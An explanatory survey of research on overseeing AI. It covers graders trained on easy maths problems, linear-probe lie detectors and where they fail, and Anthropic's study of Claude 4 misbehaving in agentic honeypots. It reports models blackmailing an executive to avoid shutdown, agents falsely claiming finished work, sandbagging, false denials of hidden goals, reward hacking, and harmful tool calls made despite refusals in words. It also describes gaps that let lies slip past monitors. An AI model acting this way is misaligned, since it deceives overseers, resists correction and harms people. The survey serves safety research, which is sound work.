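Developers have to train on examples that are easy enough for people to label, but whether the training carries over depends partly on what the model finds hard. Questions that are easy for people but hard for models could be especially useful, because people can label them reliably. Kordi and colleagues found such questions in their data.

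### A grader trained on easier mathematics

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a grader trained on easy problems might carry over to hard ones better than a solver. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels. It treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. The models could learn from solutions to the easy problems but saw only the questions for the hard ones.

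The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a solver on solutions to easy problems.
2. Train a process reward model on easy problems to predict whether each step of a solution is correct.
3. Let the solver attempt hard problems, and use the grader either to choose among its solutions or to train it further.

The researchers mainly chose answers by weighted voting. They multiplied the grader's scores for each step to get a score for the whole solution, then added up the scores of solutions that reached the same final answer. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and a fourth ends in 15, with a score of 0.9. An ordinary vote picks 12, while the weighted vote picks 15 by 0.9 to 0.4.

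Weighted voting beat ordinary voting, especially on the harder problems. The approach also worked for programming, where a grader trained on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each harder problem. This raised the share of fully correct solutions from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7% on interview-level problems, and from 0% to 3% on competition problems.

These results show that a grader trained on easy problems can help with harder ones. But a grader can't choose a correct solution if the solver hasn't produced one, so Sun and colleagues also used the grader to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. This let the solver practise on hard questions without anyone supplying the answers.

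They used two main training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring solutions more likely through many small adjustments to the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of solutions, one better than the other. The iterative version of DPO repeats this with new solutions. The table gives accuracy for 7-billion-parameter solvers that started from two different sets of training solutions.

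| Training set | Method | Practice questions | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| | PPO, final answers only | Easy | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| | PPO with grader | All | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath | Before reinforcement learning | None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| | PPO, final answers only | Easy | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
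| | PPO with grader | All | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| | Iterative DPO with grader | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| | Iterative DPO with grader | All | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

With the first training set, PPO raised accuracy by 17.2 percentage points on easy problems but only 2.7 on hard ones. Judging from the percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the solver got about 41 more easy problems right and about seven more hard ones.

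About five of those seven came from PPO on easy questions, with rewards only for correct final answers. Adding the grader and practice on hard questions gained about two more, and also about two with the second training set. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

With the second training set, iterative DPO on all questions reduced hard accuracy from 14.9% to 10.7%, a loss of about 11 problems. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 28.8% to 29.2%, because the solver had improved on easy problems, so the overall score alone would not have revealed the loss.

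The same method did better when the solver practised only on easy questions, so practising on hard questions may have caused the drop in performance. The grader was the only source of reward on the hard questions, which makes reward hacking more likely. But PPO with a grader did not show the same drop, so this explanation is uncertain. Weighted voting carries less risk of reward hacking because the solver does not learn from the grader's scores.

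### Right answers with faulty steps

Sun and colleagues judged their graders mainly by whether they led to more correct final answers, not by how accurately they marked each step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the marking directly in *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 solutions that 12 open models had written for problems from four sets. From easiest to hardest, the sets were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems.

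Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first faulty step in each solution. The researchers consulted up to five experts for each one and kept a solution only if three agreed. They started each set with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers.

Some solutions with right answers turned out to contain faulty steps. The share rose steeply with difficulty:

- GSM8K: 3.5%
- MATH: 18.8%
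- OlympiadBench: 32.2%
- Omni-MATH: 51.8%

A simple example of this kind of error is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same method would wrongly reduce 13/34 to 1/4.

Longer solutions explain little of the rise, because solutions in Omni-MATH were on average only about 1.6 times as long as those in GSM8K. If each step had carried the same risk of error, the share would have risen from 3.5% to only about 6%. Either the steps must have become less reliable, or the solvers must have become more likely to reach the right answer despite a mistake.

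The exact percentages depend on which models wrote the solutions, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But the share was higher on harder problems for every model Zheng and colleagues used, so the trend does not come only from the mix of models.

Anyone who checks only the answers will miss this failure. A right answer on GSM8K is good evidence of sound reasoning, so a developer may come to rely on it. But on Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish them from the sound ones. Training that rewards right answers will also reward the faulty steps that led to them.

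The problem is worse for proofs, medical recommendations and plans, where people need sound reasoning and often have no separate answer to check. They must then rely on a person or a model to check the steps.

### Graders that look good on easy problems

*ProcessBench* asked graders to find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there was none. The score is again called F1, but here it combines a grader's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on sound ones. A grader gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the first faulty step.

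Many existing process reward models did much worse on olympiad problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, scored 70.8 on GSM8K and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. General language models also scored lower on harder problems, but the best ones had smaller drops. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 93.2 to 82.4 on the same two benchmarks.

One cause is how developers label training data. Expert labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically. A model continues a partial solution several times, and the latest step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. But a good solver may recover from a mistake, and a poor one may fail after a correct step, so the labels measure the chance of eventual success more than whether the step is correct.

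*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with labels from people and from another language model. The table shows the resulting graders' scores, followed by those of the team's best grader.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
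| Language model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Continuations and language model combined (larger grader) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

The grader with automatic labels was the best of the first three on GSM8K and the worst on both olympiad sets. A developer who tested them only on school problems would have picked the one that carried over least. The grader with human labels carried over best, although it had the fewest training examples, all from MATH.

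Testing graders by the answers they choose can be just as misleading. When each of the first three graders picked the best of eight solutions, the one trained on automatic labels led to the most right answers and the one trained on human labels to the fewest. The differences were small, and none beat a simple vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test counts a right answer as a success even if the reasoning is wrong, so a strict grader that rejects such solutions may score lower than a lenient one that approves them.

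The researchers trained their best grader only on examples where the automatic labels and the language model agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 60% of the data. This grader also had 72 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the other three graders, so its better scores don't come from the labels alone.

On the harder problems, the grader with human labels failed mostly by missing errors, which are less visible than false alarms. It located the first error in 53% of faulty solutions on GSM8K but 30% on Omni-MATH, while its approval of sound solutions fell only from 95% to 86%.

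If an operator has already checked the final answers, we estimate that about 47% of the solutions such a grader approves would still be faulty, compared with 52% before grading. Out of 100 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, about 52 have a faulty step and 48 are sound. The grader with human labels located 28% of the faulty steps, so it would pass about 37 faulty solutions along with 41 sound ones. With the best grader in the table, about 33% of the approved solutions would be faulty. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a grader that flags the wrong step of a faulty solution would still reject it.

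### Stronger solvers and harder proofs

Graders may miss more errors partly because the solver is stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that graders were worse at recognizing correct solutions to harder problems, but that difficulty had no predictable effect on how well they caught errors. That depended more on the solver, because stronger solvers made errors that were harder to spot.

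This might explain part of the decline on *ProcessBench*, which left the weaker solvers out of its two olympiad sets, so the harder problems also had stronger solvers. This is usually true in practice too, since people give their hardest problems to their best models.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested graders on strong models' solutions to hard problems. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests. Most of the problems asked for a proof or another open-ended response. Experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification.

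Zhang and colleagues' best grader scored 37.3 at finding the first error on the new test, compared with an average of 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. Its score of 71.1 on Omni-MATH is probably the fairer comparison, but is still nearly twice as high. The new test had harder problems, stronger solvers, more proofs and stricter marking, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

Pandit and colleagues found that weak graders approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's two summary scores imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Llama Guard 3 failed in the same way on the agent logs, by not flagging problems.

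GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 87% on single steps and 90% on whole solutions. A solution counted as wrong if any step was wrong. GPT-5 was less accurate at finding the first error, scoring 69.7. It had also written some of the solutions itself, which might have affected the result. Still, the test shows that a strong general model can grade hard proofs far better than a specialist grader trained on ordinary competition problems.

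### Grading in 2026

Newer process reward models have improved, but they don't help in every use. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, start from the fact that a solution can recover from a mistake. For each step, their grader estimates the probability α that a sound solution becomes faulty and the probability β that a faulty one becomes sound again. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

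p(new) = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

If p is 0.9, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the new probability is 0.72 + 0.01, or 0.73. Because this calculation links every step to the final one, the grader can learn from final answers as well as from step-by-step labels.

The researchers used several graders to train a solver. When at least one of the solver's attempts at a problem was right, it learned from the final answers. On the problems it found hardest, every attempt was wrong and the final answers could not show which attempt was better, so a grader scored the steps.

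| Reward in training | MATH test problems | AIME | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.6% | 23.3% | 59.2% |
| Final answers only | 88.2% | 23.3% | 63.0% |
| Added grader with step labels only | 83.4% | 16.7% | 59.0% |
| Added grader from Zhang and colleagues | 86.8% | 31.1% | 63.3% |
| Added new grader | 88.4% | 38.9% | 65.4% |

Training with the grader that had learned only from step labels made the solver better at MATH but worse at AIME, a difficult American school math competition. This resembles the loss with iterative DPO, but the exact figures are uncertain because AIME contests have few problems. The new grader gave the best results on AIME and on average, so process reward models can help with hard problems if they are good enough.

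The new grader averaged only 65.8 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 73.5 for the version of Zhang and colleagues' grader in the table, but it was more useful in training. A version that learned only from final answers was almost as good as the full one at choosing solutions, but scored nearly 10 points lower on *ProcessBench*. A grader that does well at one job may not do well at another, so developers need to test it on the job they want it to do.

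The choice of grader also seems to matter more when answers are harder to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared several ways of grading a model's answers against known correct ones during training. The choice made little difference on data with easily checked answers, but on data with more complicated answers, a strong language model was a much more useful grader than fixed rules.

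Research-level mathematics is harder still. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes checking AI-written proofs as one of the main bottlenecks in using language models for research. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one false claim can undermine a whole proof even if every later step follows from it. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last may miss the false claim.

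In *GTBench* (2026), a language model and human experts graded proofs in graduate-level graph theory, and their agreement was mostly moderate. The model seemed to struggle with subtle errors in definitions. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that model graders tended to reject research-level proofs for imprecision that human mathematicians would consider insignificant.

Strong general models can grade competition solutions well, but specialist graders often do much worse on problems harder than their training data. Developers still need experts to check the graders' work on research-level proofs. Today's best models are stronger than many of those in these studies and probably grade better, but they also write the solutions that need grading, and errors in those solutions may be harder to find.

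Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a proof in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Most questions about whether an action is safe can't be written this way.

### From correctness to safety

These studies measure whether answers and solutions are correct and do not test safety behaviour. If a model answers college questions well after training on school questions, that does not show that its refusals or honesty will carry over to harder tasks.

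Hase and colleagues' explanation suggests that safety could carry over if a model already knows which actions are harmful in complicated situations, since a few simple examples might be enough to make it use that knowledge. But knowing that an action is harmful does not ensure that a model will avoid it. An exam question only requires a correct answer, while in other tasks an unsafe shortcut may help the model finish, so its training may reward the shortcut.

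The results on graders apply more directly to safety, because developers use similar models to check behavior and provide rewards. But safety often requires a much lower error rate. A grader that only slightly favors correct solutions can still improve a weighted vote, whereas if a safety grader catches 30% of dangerous actions, the other 70% go ahead.

The errors in these studies were also mostly honest mistakes by models trying to solve a problem. A model that has learned to please its grader could be more likely to make errors the grader misses. A grader's accuracy on ordinary mistakes may therefore overstate its accuracy on such a model's errors, which matters for any plan to have AI systems grade one another's safety research.

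Developers can at least test for failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. They can measure missed errors and false alarms separately at each level of difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did. They can also use cases known to be faulty. *Beyond Benchmarks* asks models to prove research-level statements that later work has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so nobody has to find the error in it. A safety team could insert known violations into long records of an agent's work and count how many the grader catches.

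This works only for faults that people know how to create or recognize. *ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of its solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree. Among the faulty solutions it kept, the first three experts agreed on 67% of those from GSM8K but only 48% of those from Omni-MATH. If developers build a safety test the same way, they will leave out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge, which is where developers most need a reliable grader.

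## Lie detectors trained on simple statements

When graders can't check a model's answer, it would help to know whether the model itself treats the answer as false. Some researchers look for signs of this in the model's internal activity. They train detectors on statements that anyone can check, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and hope the detectors will also catch lies that people can't spot.

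### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token in each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads such a list. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical version:

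P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, and μ is the average of these lists over the training examples. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the corresponding weight in w and adds up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts only w to make the probabilities match the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

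Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Training them requires labeled examples. People can label plain statements reliably, but to label an agent's report on a long task, someone has to check what the agent did and also work out what the model believed.

Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher lie score than a randomly chosen honest answer. For a probe that detects truth, AUROC compares true and false statements instead. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

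### Two reporters that agree on easy questions

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how training on easy cases could go wrong. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast the picture correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

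They train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- A **direct translator** takes what the predictor represents about the world and puts it in human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

As with the coin at the end of the level, training doesn't separate the two, because they give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. In those cases, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labeling the simple cases sometimes make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

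Christiano and colleagues think training could well produce the direct translator, since the predictor already contains the information the translator needs. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they keep looking if a method has even one plausible way to fail.

A linear probe could pick up what people believe rather than what is true. It is about the simplest reporter possible and can't compute those beliefs itself, but a large language model may already represent them because they help to predict what people write.

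### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes trained on easy questions still identify the correct answer when the questions are harder and the model answers wrongly. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 31 + 24 = 65 and rejects 55.

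The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Because Alice's answers are correct, a probe could do well in training by tracking either the truth or the answer the model was about to give.

On average, the best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%. The share recovered varied by subject, from 92% for judging whether a review was positive to 40% for science questions.

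Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer instead. A high score on Alice's easy questions did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of probe. The researchers got good results by choosing the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well as the best one on the easy questions.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual internal activity rather than predicting the right answer. They fitted it only to Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

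These results show that a model's activations can reveal the truth even when its answer is false. But the researchers trained the models on correct answers as well as wrong ones, which may have made the truth easier to find. The experiment is also only a partial test for the human simulator, because it compares the truth with what the model will answer, not with what a person would believe.

### From instructed lies to realistic ones

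Bob's mistakes are a fixed habit, but a deployed model might lie to achieve a goal. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested whether a probe trained on simple instructed lies could detect deception in more realistic scenarios.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then insert the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They train the probe to tell which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of the response, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false. It therefore has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's activations.

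This probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. These scenarios are much more complex than simple facts about whales. But the probe sometimes flagged honest responses. Later work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play, so they may have learned to detect something broader than deception.

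Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the detector on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 in a game where the model had explicit instructions to lie, but 0.518 for deliberate underperformance. It was only 0.374 when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, so the detector usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

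Probes trained on examples from the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the necessary information, but the original probe did not carry over. Training with different instructions raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best instructions for each collection in hindsight raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each expected kind of deception, but this requires operators to know what kinds to expect.

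*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also found that the kind of lie matters. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general signal exists, but training on plain statements alone may not find it.

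Probes trained on plain statements scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies in the original model but 0.62 in the version trained for chat. Developers who train a model further may therefore need to retest their probes.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed to transfer to new tasks, although they transferred better between some pairs of tasks than others. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that even superficial changes in how a statement was presented made truth harder to read from the activations.

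### More steps and longer inputs

Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder by adding steps. Probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on statements that combined two facts, but they did much worse when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain information about whether those statements were true, but the first probe could not use it.

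Scores on arithmetic fell similarly as the number of operations rose from one to three. With one form of prompt, even a probe trained on the three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on them. A probe can't detect whether a statement is true if the model has not computed this. The four models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the decline.

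Long inputs can be a serious problem by themselves. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by people rather than lies by the model, but they read activations in the same way as lie detectors. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

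This probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a 100,000-token prompt with the same 20 high scores, the average is almost exactly −1.

The probe's overall test error was only 6.18%, partly because the measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but the overall error can then be low even when the probe fails almost completely on one kind of input.

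Kramár and colleagues found a remedy that did not need long training examples. Their chosen probe averages scores within short stretches of text and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. Using the highest score can also produce many false alarms. Another of their designs that did so caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. Google has since used this research to deploy probes in Gemini.

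### A high score with many missed lies

AUROC is an average over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Suppose a probe scores 100 lies and 1,000 honest reports:

- 20 of the lies score higher than every honest report.
- The other 80 lies score higher than 970 of the honest reports but lower than the remaining 30.

A lie scores higher than an honest report in 20 × 1,000 + 80 × 970 = 97,600 of the 100,000 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.976. If the operator can accept false alarms on at most 1% of honest reports, or 10 in total, the threshold has to be above 20 of the 30 high-scoring honest reports. The probe then catches only 20% of the lies. Catching the rest would require a false-alarm rate of 3%.

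Operators often need a low false-alarm rate because lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 reports are lies, a detector that catches 20 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest reports raises 999 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a real case much like this one. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and checked the agents' reports against records of their actions. In one task, an agent used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the right ones. A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how many of the 37 runs with false claims the probe caught.

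| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The false-alarm rate is for a single turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few false claims. The researchers also replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model and ran the probe on that model's activations, not Gemini's.

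### Larger and more varied training sets

The strongest recent results come from training on many kinds of falsehood. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. About half the transcripts contained a statement the model should have known was false. They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a second task alongside the user's.

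After each of the agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". This makes the probe's task easier, because it only has to judge a short answer instead of a complicated action.

On one set of agent tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.977. The probe also caught more harmful steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data. On most of the larger models, simple linear probes did nearly as well as more complex ones, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the more complex probes.

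The probes also worked on most of a group of models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, although *Did you lie?* (2026) had found probes ineffective on seven of the same models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. A probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, the model did not pursue the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The probe may have been right not to flag them, since the model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that setting. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed what it did with business customers.

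The agents in these tests were following instructions to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that deceives on instruction may be playing a role, and one trained to deceive may have learned a reflex with no such aim.

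Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simpler lies also catch strategic ones. They do not claim that the detectors will fail. Until such a test exists, a detector that raises no alarm could mean either that the model is honest or that the detector has missed a lie.

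## Claude: safety training in chat, behaviour with tools

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a detailed account of a case where training failed to prevent misbehavior, and of the further training that largely fixed the problem. The Claude 4 models, released in 2025, had received almost all their safety training in chat. They then misbehaved when they could use tools in honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave.

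### An email agent about to be replaced

In the best-known scenario, from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model called Alex manages email for a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an executive named Kyle will shut it down that day and replace it with a model that has opposite goals. It also learns from other emails that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 79%. Models from other companies behaved similarly, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (96%) and GPT-4.1 (80%).

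The researchers had closed off the alternatives to blackmail by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary work, and Anthropic knew of no real cases. When the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. Still, the models' habit of refusing harmful requests did not stop them from choosing a harmful action themselves.

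### Why chat training might not reach tools

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

1. The safety training accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.
2. Other training, such as training for coding, had a harmful side effect.
3. The safety training had a gap. It hardly covered work with tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text.

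They think the third is largely responsible. In their view, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like an AI in such a story, probably because of the science fiction in its training data. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the character of Claude.

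Kutasov and colleagues also found that better safety examples reduced the misbehavior. Using extra documents to change the model's expectations of AI reduced it too, even with the later training unchanged. Continued reinforcement learning improved behavior further, even in a model that had received neither change.

The last result counts against the first explanation, because safety training that rewarded misbehavior should have made things worse. It is only weak evidence about the second, since the researchers used only training environments that targeted harmlessness. The success of the repairs doesn't establish the cause either, because good safety examples might work by filling a gap or by counteracting a harmful side effect of coding training.

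Another Anthropic study shows that coding training can have such a side effect. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat in coding environments that the company used for real training. The resulting misbehavior spread to safety tests and realistic agentic tasks, according to a summary by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well again in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. So the second explanation remains possible for Claude 4, but the study also supports the idea of a gap between chat and agentic tasks, whatever caused the misbehavior.

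More varied safety training did help in that study, as did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable there. This makes the model less likely to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Anthropic has used this method in many of its coding environments since Claude 4. However, the method can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice that they presented as educational. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt repeated the educational framing. Training the model on its own responses removed the problem.

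Researchers outside Anthropic have found a similar gap between how models behave in chat and how they behave with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared what six models wrote with the tool calls they made. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out with a tool. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times in total. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found many more violations when models could use tools, even on prompts they had always refused in plain chat.

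*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, chat and tool behaviour differed on 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five, so a weaker signal can't be the whole explanation. In these studies a user asks for something harmful, whereas in Anthropic's scenario the model comes up with the harmful idea itself, so a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

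### Safe actions and the reasons for them

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix, training on scenarios like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

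| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Honeypots, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, safe actions with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Honeypots, safe actions with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

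Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in scenarios much like the test, removed only about a third of the misbehavior. In Slutzky and colleagues' experiments, student models also copied a safe teacher well in training but did much worse on new tasks.

The researchers then changed how they produced the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation. These instructions asked the model to think carefully, be open and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed them before training, so the new model saw only the responses. In one response, the assistant noted that altering performance data would be falsification, acknowledged that the comparison with its rival was unfair, and planned to object through proper channels. A response produced without the instructions also ruled out sabotage, but was mostly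 about the practical situation.

Training on the more thoughtful responses cut misbehavior to about 3%. Some repeat measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They had switched off the model's hidden reasoning, so "reasons" here means the explanation in the visible response. The experiment does not isolate reasons perfectly, since instructions to be open and to defer to humans may have changed other things about the responses.

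They also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used in training Claude, but this worked even less well than selecting any transcript with a safe action. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of good behavior in this setting.

### Three million tokens of advice

The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which the assistant advises a user who has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The data contained no honeypots. In one example, a security specialist at a power company wants to let automated defenses shut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The assistant declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it is easy to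 reverse. It says the company's leaders and engineers should make the decision.

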